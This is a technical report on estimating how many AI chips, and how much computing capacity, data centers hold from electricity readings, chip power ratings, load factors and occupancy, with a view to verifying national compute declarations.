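Hourly electricity readings are more useful. Miners often shut down when power is expensive, and some are paid to do so when the grid is short of power. ERCOT enlisted up to 1,530 MW of large customers, many of them miners, to cut their use at peak times. A flat load that nearly disappears on the hottest afternoons is more likely to be a mine than an AI data center, though an AI site that switched to its own generators would look similar in the utility's readings. Mining's electricity use also tends to rise and fall with the price of bitcoin. In a government model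 cited by the Congressional Research Service, each $1,000 rise is associated with another 0.58 TWh of US consumption, so a $20,000 swing would change it by about 12 TWh.

Some cryptocurrency mines take power directly from a generating plant. In New York, on-site generation supplied 1.6 of the 7.7 TWh attributed to 11 mining operators. In its survey of power plants, EIA found that total generation at five small plants with mines rose sharply from 2021, and that the plants used a growing share of it on site. The same kind of records could help expose an AI data center that a state had hidden inside a power plant, if someone outside the plant could verify the figures.

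Illegal mining complicates a search for undeclared AI sites. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 but still accounted for about 21% of bitcoin mining that December. An unexplained load in such a country could be an illegal mine, or it could be a secret AI data center that the state claims is one, and inspectors would need to see the machines to tell which.

### When a mine becomes an AI data center

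Cryptocurrency mining companies already have the large grid connections that AI developers can wait years for, and some have begun to house AI servers. When a mine converts completely to AI servers, s at that site rises from zero to nearly one while the grid connection stays the same. EIA reported that each of two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale could require up to 500 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a connection of that size could power about 200,000 B200s without a new interconnection request.

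Old filings may not reflect a site's current use because they record what the developer planned when applying. In December 2025, cryptocurrency mining made up about 9% of ERCOT's large-load requests, or roughly 20 GW, and data centers made up 73%. An analyst who permanently excluded the mining requests would miss any sites that later switched to AI.

Annual electricity consumption might not reveal that a cryptocurrency mine has been converted to an AI data center. A 100 MW mine that averages 80 MW uses as much energy in a year as an AI data center that also averages 80 MW. Monthly readings would be more likely to show the change, since consumption should fall when the operator removes the mining machines and rise again as it installs AI servers. The AI load should also respond less to electricity prices than the mining load did.

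Converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI usually requires building work, even if its grid connection doesn't change. Miners often stack their machines in containers, which are poorly suited to dense AI racks. New chillers at a known mine are therefore a good reason to reconsider the share of its power attributed to accelerators. Core Scientific's Denton campus still lacked such chillers in October 2025.

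### Mixed campuses and cloud regions

A large cloud company sells ordinary computing, storage and accelerator time from the same region, a group of data centers usually near one another. If the utility's meter for such a campus records an average of 60 MW and the annual PUE is 1.2, the computing equipment draws an average of 50 MW. That could run 6,900 H100s at full load if s is 20%, or 27,600 if s is 80%. The operator can replace ordinary servers with accelerators over time, so last year's value of s may be out of date.

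Three kinds of records could divide the load more precisely:

| Record | What it separates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from each feeder, the cable that supplies a building | Buildings | One building may contain both kinds of server |
| Submeters inside the building | Halls, rows or racks | The operator controls the meters |
| Tenant leases | Capacity reserved for each customer | A tenant may run both kinds of server |

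Submeters are the most informative, and many sites already have them to calculate PUE, often at the output of the battery systems. If each battery system supplies one hall, its meter also measures that hall's consumption. An inspector who has identified the equipment in each hall could then calculate s by adding up the readings from the accelerator halls.

The submeter readings, plus cooling and electrical losses, should also add up to the utility's total. If 3 MW of IT power were missing from the readings, it could be supplying about 2,100 H100s in a room the operator had left off the plan. This check wouldn't catch an operator who replaced ordinary servers with accelerators in a declared hall, so inspectors would have to return and look at the racks.

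Leases are easier to use when the tenant specializes in AI. If CoreWeave rents an entire building, s is probably close to one there, whereas Microsoft could use a leased building for almost any kind of computing. Leases specify reserved capacity, so shares calculated from them suit the capacity route. The energy route requires a share of energy, which can be calculated from submeter readings.

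## Chip generations and performance per watt

An analyst who has worked out how much power goes to accelerators still needs to know which accelerators they are. If they use 100 MW of IT power, the site could hold 108,000 A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, or 48,000 B200s in GB200 racks. The A100s would have a computing capacity of 34,000 H100e and the B200s 121,000. An analyst who mistook the B200s for A100s would report more than twice as many chips as the site has and underestimate its computing capacity by 72%.

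If P is the accelerators' share of IT power and h is the number of H100e per chip, then

chips = P / p

capacity = P × h / p

A new generation usually raises both power per chip (p) and performance per watt (h / p). Assuming too new a generation therefore usually makes the estimated chip count too low and the estimated capacity too high, and assuming too old a generation does the reverse.

### The main accelerators

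| Accelerator | TDP | p | Dense 8-bit operations per second | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 0.93 kW | 624 trillion | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 | 700 W | 1.45 kW | 1,979 trillion | 1.00 | 690 |
| H20 | 400 W | 1.11 kW | 296 trillion | 0.15 | 135 |
| B200, eight-chip server | 1,000 W | 2.04 kW | 4,500 trillion | 2.27 | 1,120 |
| B200, GB200 rack | 1,200 W | 2.09 kW | 5,000 trillion | 2.53 | 1,210 |
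| B300, GB300 rack | 1,400 W | 2.22 kW | 5,000 trillion | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| Rubin, Vera Rubin rack | 2,300 W (unofficial) | 3.6–3.8 kW | 17,500 trillion | 8.84 | 2,330–2,460 |
| Google TPU v7 | – | 1.67 kW | about 4,600 trillion | 2.33 | 1,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 0.87 kW | 1,299 trillion | 0.66 | 750 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 W | 0.7–0.9 kW | about 400 trillion | 0.20 | 220–290 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | 1.56 kW | about 1,500 trillion | 0.75 | 480 |

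For most of the Nvidia chips, p is the server power per GPU listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), multiplied by the usual IT overhead of 1.14. The H20's value is an estimate that assumes the rest of its server draws as much power as the rest of an H100 server.

Power figures for custom and Chinese chips are less certain. Amazon has not published specifications for Trainium2, so its 0.87 kilowatts is Epoch AI's estimate. The figures for the TPU v7 and the 910C come from dividing the site totals in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which, for example, equated 118,000 Ascend 910Cs with 184 MW and 89,000 H100e. The resulting 1.56 kilowatts per 910C equals the 600 kilowatts of Huawei's CloudMatrix system divided by its 384 packages, so it includes no power for storage and other equipment outside the system. Adding the usual 14% for that equipment would lower the 910C to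 about 420 H100e per MW.

The 910B row is the least certain. *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* lists the chip at 400 watts and 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the table is based on the assumption that the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits.

The power use of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is not settled either. Tom's Hardware, citing an unofficial source, reports that Nvidia raised the chip's rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The table uses the server makers' cooling allowances of 227 to 240 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kilowatts each, which would give about 3,540 H100e per MW. Hashrate Index gives two power settings for the rack, and even the lower one, 190 kilowatts, works out to 2.6 kilowatts per GPU before counting any other equipment. Nvidia's design must therefore hold the chips below their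 maximum power. An analyst who used the wrong figure would misjudge a Rubin site's capacity by a third to a half.

Newer chips don't always do more 8-bit computing per watt. The B300 does slightly less than the B200 because, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* explains, Nvidia used the extra power for memory and 4-bit performance. The drop is larger for Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI's projections for one future building imply about 280 H100e per MW for the 950DT version, some 40% less than for the older 910C. Epoch AI puts the 950 at about half an H100 and thinks Huawei shrank the silicon to get more working chips out of a less mature manufacturing process. An analyst who assumed that each generation does more per watt would overestimate the capacity of China's newest sites.

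### Precision and sparsity

A chip's data sheet can list several speeds, partly because speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed. The choice of precision matters little for most comparisons, because an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 at either 8 or 16 bits, and a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast. (The A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its 8-bit figure is for integers.) Rubin is an exception, because it is 8.8 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits but only about four times as fast at 16. An agreement that measured capacity at 16 bits would therefore count a stock of Rubin chips as less than half the size that an 8-bit measure would.

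Sparsity can double a chip's quoted speed. Recent Nvidia chips can skip multiplications involving zeros when the zeros occur in a regular pattern among a model's numbers, and Nvidia often quotes the speed this allows. Epoch AI halves such figures because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. This reduces the H100's headline figure from 3,958 trillion operations per second to 1,979 trillion.

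Data-sheet labels are not always reliable. Nvidia's page for its GB300 system lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for 72 GPUs "without sparsity," or 10,000 trillion each. In a comparison of its chip generations, Nvidia gives the same GPU 5,000 trillion dense and 10,000 trillion sparse. The lower figure is almost certainly the dense one, so an analyst who trusted the label would credit every GB300 site with twice its capacity. Nvidia's manual for the eight-chip B300 server gives 72,000 trillion and doesn't mention sparsity. Nvidia marks Rubin's 17,500 trillion as dense. Compared with the 10,000 trillion listed for each GB300 GPU, Rubin would look 1.75 times as fast, but the ratio between the dense figures is 3.5.

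Even a correct H100e figure measures only theoretical arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100 and counts as one H100e, although its memory is 43% faster. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early Rubin racks delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 racks when running DeepSeek R1, while the table implies a ratio of only about two. Huawei's chips probably perform worse than their H100e figures suggest, since Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's.

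### Four sites compared

| Site | Capacity | IT power | H100e per MW | Basis for the chip type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 H100e | 946 MW | 1,175 | Company filing, partly about plans |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 H100e | 340 MW | 810 | Company statements |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 818,000 H100e | 1,037 MW | 790 | Company statement for the first buildings, inference for the rest |
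| Horinger (Huawei) | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | 480 | Inference |

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its capacity. It also estimates that New Carlisle has the most power of any site it covers but ranks third in capacity.

The Colossus ratios partly reflect the chips installed there. xAI's owner said the first site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and Epoch AI dates the addition of 30,000 B200s to July 2025. Those B200s are 13% of the chips but provide 27% of the capacity, and adding them raised the site's ratio from about 720 H100e per MW to 810.

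Epoch AI assumed the ratio of computing capacity to power for most of New Carlisle. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 686,000 H100e on 910 MW for the first 16 buildings. That is 754 per MW, exactly Epoch AI's value for Trainium2, so dividing the two totals only recovers the assumed ratio. However, Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there, which is within 10% of the number that Epoch AI's power figure at the time, 398 MW, would support. The next two buildings add 132,000 H100e on 127 MW, or about 1,040 per MW. That is close to the ratio Epoch AI projects for later buildings with Trainium3, so it presumably assumed the newer chip for these two as well, although its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2.

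Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* likewise infers a mix of 910Cs and 910Bs, partly from which chips were available. A revision to another Huawei site, at Wuhu, shows how much a capacity estimate can depend on the assumed mix. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut the site's capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. At the 910C's power per chip, 199 MW would support about 128,000 chips. The new mix has 173,000, including 84,000 H20s and 33,000 910Bs. The estimated number of chips rose by about a third while capacity fell by nearly half, a revision that did not require any physical change at the site.

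### Assigning a chip mix

When a company doesn't disclose which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI infers their type from the owner and their generation from the opening date. Google mostly uses its own TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, while Meta, xAI and Microsoft rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that chips begin operating one quarter after they are sold. It assumes TPU v6e and v7 chips for a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, and B200s for a Microsoft site that was operating by the second quarter of 2025.

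A building's design is little help in identifying the chips inside. SemiAnalysis notes that Amazon's Trainium2 data centers have the same design as its ordinary cloud data centers from five years earlier.

A wrong owner or date can greatly change the capacity estimate. In October 2026, Epoch AI tentatively named Meta as the chip owner at a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and replaced some of the projected Rubin chips with B300s. The projected capacity fell by 39%, although the changelog lists no change in power.

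The one-quarter lag is also approximate. CoreWeave once took about three months to install hardware and had cut this to weeks by late 2025, but earlier that year overheating racks delayed many GB200s for months. Such delays matter because Nvidia's product mix changes quickly. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the B300 already accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, and the H100 for less than a tenth.

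A company that rents chips at many sites needs a different method. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, with an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. It divides the added power among the chip types in proportion to

units sold × p

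Suppose OpenAI added 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s, drawing 1.5 kW each, and a million A100s, drawing 1 kW each. Dividing the 100 MW in proportion to the total power draw of each model sold gives 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, or 40,000 chips of each. This weighting keeps the chip counts in the same ratio as the sales. Splitting the megawatts equally would give about 33,000 H100s and 50,000 A100s.

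For the end of 2025, this method gives a median of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate would have been 1.31 million if all 1.9 GW had powered H100s, and 2.30 million if it had all powered B200s in GB200 racks. The range also allows for a 10% chance that OpenAI was quoting facility power.

Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate against OpenAI's cloud computing spending, a useful check because it doesn't rely on power data. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e at rental prices from the time. The two methods were further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending. A leading developer may get new chips sooner than the average buyer, in which case an estimate based on the sales mix would understate its capacity.

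### A fleet of old and new chips

Suppose a state has 100 MW of accelerator power, half of it on A100s and half on B200s in GB200 racks. The table compares that fleet with three simpler assumptions:

| Chips on 100 MW | Number of chips | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Half the power on A100s, half on B200s | 78,000 | 77,000 H100e |
| All H100s | 69,000 | 69,000 H100e |
| All A100s | 108,000 | 34,000 H100e |
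| All B200s | 48,000 | 121,000 H100e |

An analyst who assumed every chip was an H100 would undercount both the chips and the capacity by only 11% or 12%, because the H100 falls between the other two chips and the errors largely cancel. This is partly luck. If three quarters of the power went to B200s, the analyst would overcount the chips by 10% and undercount the capacity by 31%.

The assumption would also obscure which chips provide most of the capacity. The 24,000 B200s are 31% of the chips but provide 78% of the computing capacity. If the state declared only the A100s, it would disclose more than two thirds of its chips but less than a quarter of its capacity.

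Power and the exact number of chips are not enough to determine capacity. A fleet of about 25,000 A100s and 53,000 H100s would also have 78,000 chips and use 100 MW, but it would provide only 61,000 H100e. A state could falsely declare that fleet, pass checks on its electricity use and total chip count, and understate its capacity by more than a fifth. Inspectors would have to identify the chip models to catch this.

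### How long chips stay in use

Contracts and accounts indicate how long owners expect to use their chips. Epoch AI, citing SemiAnalysis, says five-year rental contracts are typical, and it assumes that xAI writes off its hardware over six years. Berkeley Lab's electricity model assumes a five-year lifetime. None of these figures is based on actual retirement dates. Rental prices suggest that demand for older chips lasts well beyond the next product launch. In August 2025, nearly three years after the H100 went on sale, a three-year rental still cost about $1.30 an hour, compared with about 14 cents an hour for the chip's electricity at a PUE of 1.2 and 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

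An operator with no spare power has more reason to replace its chips. A GB200-generation GPU rented for about $3.30 an hour on the same terms, so a megawatt of them could earn $1,580 an hour, compared with $890 for a megawatt of H100s. The difference is about $6 million a year. Under Epoch AI's cost model, the new servers and networking would cost $26 million, so the upgrade would take more than four years to pay for itself, even if customers rented every chip around the clock. At those prices, most owners would do better to keep the H100s and put new chips in new buildings. A state short of electricity or under a power cap might decide differently.

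Retirement affects a count of chips more than it affects total capacity, because recent sales make up most of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025 and expects it to ship another 23 million in 2026. About 64% of the capacity Nvidia had ever sold would then be less than a year old at the end of 2026. Those 23 million H100e would come from 5.9 million chips, which are a smaller share of all chips sold, since Nvidia sold 4.5 million in 2025 alone. An error in service life could therefore make the chip count in a national declaration quite wrong while barely changing the total in H100e.

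### Replacement and relocation

An operator can replace chips without altering the building. Suppose a hall with 100 MW of IT power holds 69,000 H100s, and the operator swaps them for B200s in air-cooled, eight-chip servers. The number of chips falls to 49,000, but capacity rises 62%, to 112,000 H100e. The grid connection, generators and heat load stay the same. Each new server draws more power, but the operator can put fewer in a rack. Monthly electricity readings might dip during the work, although replacing one row at a time could keep the dip small.

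Visible changes outside a data center can also mislead, because cooling equipment can change while the installed chips stay the same. At Colossus 1, xAI removed all the air-cooled chillers between September 2025 and February 2026 and switched to cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its capacity estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e for part of that period and then restored it, but listed the same chips throughout. The lower figure was a reasonable estimate of what could run, but a declaration would still have had to include every chip. Satellite images showed no major change when Anthropic took over the use of the whole site in 2026.

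The usual method of inferring chip generation from a building's opening date fails when the owner moves old chips into a new building. If an owner filled a new 100 MW hall with 69,000 used H100s, an analyst who assumed it held B300s would estimate 45,000 chips, equivalent to 114,000 H100s. Sales records wouldn't correct the mistake, because they show the original buyer, not the chips' current location.

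Resale also spreads chips among more owners. The 69,000 H100s from one upgraded hall could fill nearly 14 clusters of 5,000 chips each, a size that satellite searches may miss. An agreement that let states remove retired chips from their declarations would therefore need either evidence that the state had destroyed the chips or a record of who received them.

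## How hard the chips run: training, inference and idle time

Chips rarely draw their full rated power all year, so the energy route divides average power by the load factor, u. If a site's computing equipment draws 70 MW on average, the site has 88 MW of installed equipment at u = 0.8, or about 60,000 H100s at 1.45 kW each. At u = 0.6, it has 117 MW, or about 80,000 H100s.

### Load factor and utilization

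"Utilization" can mean load factor, but engineers also use it for the share of time that a chip has work assigned to it and for the share of its peak arithmetic speed that it achieves. If a chip has work 95% of the time, draws 75% of its rated power on average and achieves 40% of its peak speed, the figure to use in the energy formula is 75%.

The gap between assigned time and power can be large. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured AI jobs on servers with four H100s and used the results to simulate whole sites. With 80% of servers in use, a simulated 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning averaged 5.91 MW, so u was 0.59. A simple formula explains the result:

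u = busy share × busy draw + idle share × idle draw

In the simulation, an idle server drew 12% of its rated power and a busy one about 71%, so u = 0.8 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.59.

An idle chip can draw much more power with a program loaded than without one. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, found that chips often keep their clocks running fast while a program is loaded, even when it is doing almost nothing. They suspect that manufacturers did this so that chips can resume work quickly. An L40S, a smaller Nvidia GPU, drew about 110 watts during such pauses and 35 watts with no program loaded. In a controlled test, power was still high 34 minutes into a pause. For the H100, *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports 72 watts with no model loaded, about 125 watts with a model loaded but no requests, and about 400 watts while answering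 requests.

A chip waiting for memory draws even more power. To produce each token (a word or part of one), it has to read the model's parameters from memory, and much of its arithmetic hardware sits idle meanwhile. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements showing that an H100 draws about 300 watts when it handles one request at a time and 600 watts when it handles 128 together. With a single request, it draws 43% of its rated power while doing only a small fraction of the arithmetic it could.

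### Measurements on servers and whole sites

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues recorded the power of an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory once a minute while it trained models and ran stress tests. The table gives median power, and GPU utilization from the chips' own readings.

| Workload | GPU utilization | Power | Share of 10.2 kW rating |
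|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Training an image model, small batches | 36% | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Training an image model, large batches | 77% | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Training a language model | 93% | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| GPU stress test | 100% | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| GPU and CPU stress test | 100% | 8.43 kW | 83% |

The Brookhaven server drew 17% less than its rated power even in the heaviest stress test. Most of the gap seems to come from parts other than the GPUs, since Vercellino and colleagues got H100s to draw 696 of their rated 700 watts. If the server's eight GPUs drew that much, its other parts drew about 2.9 kilowatts, compared with the 4.6 kilowatts that the manufacturer's rating allows for them.

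The floor on the number of chips assumes u = 1. If H100 servers never exceed 83% of their rating, the floor for the earlier 100 MW building, which averaged 60 MW, rises from about 32,000 chips to 38,000. One server in a cool room is weak evidence for that limit, because fans use more power in a warmer room. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) provides some support, reporting similar average power in single-server and multi-server training for the most demanding workloads. Its highest average, 7.79 kilowatts, apparently comes from the same language-model run as in the table, so it doesn't independently confirm the limit.

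Newer servers often run below their rated power by design. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 GB200-generation GPUs. Meta first limited each GPU to 960 watts, 80% of its 1,200-watt rating. Each chip ran slightly slower, but more chips fit within the power budget, and Meta projected about 11% more total training speed than at full power. After measuring real racks, it raised the limit to 1,020 watts. Meta's rack of 36 GPUs could draw 72 kilowatts if every component peaked at once, but Meta budgeted only 49 kilowatts.

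With limits like these, a site can hold more chips than the maximum calculated by the capacity route. Meta planned the site around 150 MW for computing equipment, which would support at most 72,000 GPUs at 2.09 kilowatts per chip. It installed about 83,000, or one for every 1.81 kilowatts. A mild cap evidently makes commercial sense, unlike the 350-watt cap in the earlier H100 example, so other GB200 sites could also hold about 15% more GPUs than their calculated maximums.

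The energy route is less sensitive to the choice of rating because it depends on u × p, the average power per installed chip. Suppose a site averages 1.25 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Its load factor u is 0.60 if p is 2.09 kilowatts and 0.69 if p is 1.81, but the chip count is the same either way. An analyst who combined u from one rating with p from the other would get the count wrong by about 15%.

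Epoch AI estimates that whole data centers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The server measurements are consistent with this. If H100 servers spent 90% of the year training at 78% of their rated power and the rest idle at 18%, u would be 0.72.

Some clusters run well below that range. Lei and colleagues monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days in early 2026 and found that the GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at full rating. Only 32 of the GPUs were H100s or B200s, and the figure excludes the rest of each server. A commercial operator would probably keep its chips busier, but a government laboratory might not. At u = 0.42, the 70 MW load would imply 115,000 H100s.

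### Training

At hourly resolution, training looks like a steady industrial load. Thousands of chips run near their rated power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). When a large part of the fleet pauses, site power can fall toward an idle level of 20–25% within seconds and recover just as quickly.

The load swings much faster within those plateaus. In each training step, typically about once a second, the chips compute together and then exchange results. An H100's power can fall by about 80% while it communicates, according to *EasyRider* (2026). The chips also wait together while the system saves a checkpoint of the model's state, and one failed chip can stop the whole run until the operator restarts it from the last checkpoint.

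In July 2025, Dominion Energy's engineers saw such swings, of 10–15 MW, on a Virginia power line after a nearby line went out of service, and at first suspected that the grid had become unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 MW, whose load had been rising and falling every 2.5 seconds even before the outage. About a year of data also showed a 1.4-second cycle in the summer of 2024 and a 5-second cycle that was the most common over the whole period. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

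The size of a power swing gives a rough minimum for the number of chips working in step. If each H100's power draw drops by 560 watts, 80% of its rating, about 18,000 H100s must pause together to produce a 10 MW swing. The true number could be much higher, because power draw falls less in chips that compute and communicate at the same time.

### Inference

Power use for inference, the running of trained models, rises and falls with user demand. Vercellino and colleagues used Microsoft's records of request traffic to simulate a 1 MW site. The site's load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher on weekdays. On average, 60% of its servers were in use and it drew 0.53 MW, with a peak of 0.80 MW. A real operator could flatten this cycle by serving several time zones or by running less urgent jobs at night.

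For each request, the chip first reads the whole prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then writes the answer one token at a time at lower power. Operators batch requests to use the chips more efficiently, and larger batches raise average power, as *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) found on H100s. Modern serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the load fluctuates irregularly.

Gaps between requests also lower the load factor. On the university cluster, chips assigned to serving spent 61% of their running time loaded but inactive, compared with about 13% for training. Lei and colleagues replayed commercial request traffic on their own GPUs and found that the inactive share ranged from 14% to 76% across services. Applying a training load factor to an inference site could therefore substantially undercount its chips.

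### Batteries and smoothing software

Grid operators have begun to limit fast swings in demand. Southern Company, for example, allows at most 10 MW of variation at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second at a facility's grid connection, as Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) report in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. The swings at the Dominion site were about that size.

Operators can smooth the load with software or batteries. Meta's software runs dummy calculations on the chips during gaps in training, which draw up to 800 watts per GPU. It completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power profile and slowed training by less than 3%. EasyRider is a design that uses batteries in each rack to spread a sudden change in power over 30 seconds or more. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also lists smoothing features built into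 GPUs.

Dummy calculations and batteries affect a chip estimate differently. Dummy calculations use energy, so they raise u and bring the site's average power closer to its peak. Batteries mostly shift energy by seconds and lose a little of it, so the annual total stays almost the same. Either method can hide the regular power swings of training from a meter outside the building, even when the operator has nothing to conceal.

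### What meters can distinguish

| Interval between readings | Patterns an analyst could see |
|---|---|
| One year | Average load only |
| 15 minutes to an hour | Daily inference cycles, training plateaus, long stoppages |
| A few seconds | Longer pauses for checkpoints and failures |
| Half a second or less | The rhythm of training steps |
| 1/30 of a second | Faster parts of the training pattern, up to several cycles a second |
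| One ten-millionth of a second, beside the chip | Phases within a single program |

Ordinary billing meters can't record the rapid power swings of training, and the operator's own sensors may not either. Meta's monitoring system reads critical equipment every three seconds at best. The sensors in its rack power supplies average over a second and overstate consumption, so Meta corrects them against meters on the electrical panels. Dominion relied on grid instruments that report 60 times a second. Even these miss some of the fastest fluctuations, because training can cause oscillations of up to 59 cycles a second (Chatterjee 2026, *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*).

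Published classifiers can tell training from inference in the laboratory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models not in its training data. Putting a sensor on every chip would be far more intrusive than metering the building's supply.

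*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training with a building-level power meter. The method searches for the repeating cycle of training and tracks changes in its speed, which occur because every step waits for the slowest chip. With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A day has 288 such windows, so an inference site would trigger about three false alarms a day if inspectors judged each window separately.

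These results come from simulated power traces in which one large run dominates the site. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the method detects a regular schedule, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it. Real data for a better test are scarce. Some engineers at a 2026 meeting of NASPI, a North American group for grid measurement, said that load profiles from actual data centers were very hard to obtain.

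The closest test on a real site used the Dominion data. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, describe the same 100 MW site as an AI training load and apply an algorithm that finds changes in its power pattern. In a three-hour sample, the algorithm correctly marked the start and end of all five major bursts of fast activity. But it doesn't label any period as training or inference, so there is no result from a working data center to compare with the 96% and 97% accuracy figures. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power signature as an open research problem for verification.

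### Why peak power is a better guide

For counting chips, an analyst can avoid much of the uncertainty about workload by using peak power instead of the annual total. Vercellino and colleagues' simulations of the 10 MW training site show why:

| Average share of servers in use | Average power | Peak power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.38 MW | 6.08 MW |
| 40% | 3.56 MW | 7.34 MW |
| 60% | 4.74 MW | 7.31 MW |
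| 80% | 5.91 MW | 7.32 MW |

The installed equipment is the same in every row. An analyst who assumed u = 0.7 and used average power would estimate from 3.4 to 8.4 MW of equipment. Dividing peak power by 0.73 gives 10 MW in three of the four cases and 8.3 MW in the other. The peak is more stable because even a lightly used site is likely to have a few very busy hours in a year. It can still lead to too low an estimate at a site with a lot of spare capacity. The simulated 1 MW inference site never exceeded 0.46 MW when only 20% of its servers were in use on average.

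Suppose the site that averages 70 MW of IT power has a peak of 85 MW. If its equipment draws between 73% and 83% of its rating at that peak, the site has 102 to 116 MW installed, or about 71,000 to 80,000 H100s. The average alone, with u between 0.6 and 0.8, gave 60,000 to 80,000.

The analyst has to choose the peak carefully, because a site's total power may peak on a hot afternoon due to cooling, or after an outage while batteries recharge. A 15-minute average is also safer than a one-second reading, which might catch a brief surge.

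Power caps further complicate the estimate. Meta's software starts to reduce GPU power when part of the electrical system reaches 97% of its limit, so a peak there may reflect that limit rather than the most the chips could draw. In that case, the analyst should divide the peak by the power budgeted per chip.

For a national estimate, the analyst needs each site's own peak load. Sites are busiest at different times, so the peak of their combined load would understate installed capacity.

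## Data centers built but not filled

Load factor measures how hard the installed equipment runs, but some buildings have little or no equipment installed. The capacity route accounts for this with occupancy, o, the fraction of the built IT capacity that is filled. The 100 MW building from the earlier examples can run at most 49,000 H100s at a peak PUE of 1.4. That maximum falls to 35,000 at 71% occupancy and to about 10,000 at 20%. Both percentages appear in recent reports from China.

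A building that looks finished may be in any of these states:

| State | Records that can reveal it | Records that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shell without power | Utility's connection date; images with no chillers or generators | Images of the roof and walls |
| Power but no chips | Meter readings near zero; cold cooling units | Grid filings, permits, counts of cooling units |
| Chips installed but not commissioned | Delivery records; inspection | Meter readings, which are still low |
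| Chips running with few customers | Inspection; a low but steady metered load | Annual electricity use combined with a normal load factor |

A data center's occupancy is zero until the chips arrive. Chips count in full once they are installed in racks, even if nobody uses them, and an honest declaration would include them all.

Metered power alone may not distinguish a full hall of idle servers from a partly filled hall of busy ones. The H100 server at Brookhaven drew 18% of its rated power when idle, so a hall with 10 MW of such servers and no customers would draw 1.8 MW. A hall a quarter full would draw the same if its servers ran at 72% of their rated power. The full hall would have 6,900 H100s and the quarter-full one 1,700.

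### Idle AI centers in China

The best-known figure for idle AI data centers is a claim that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused, which Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review in March 2025. Chen cited Chinese news outlets for the figure and also interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). TechSpot, drawing on Chen's article, reported that companies and local governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and completed at least 150 of them by the end of 2024.

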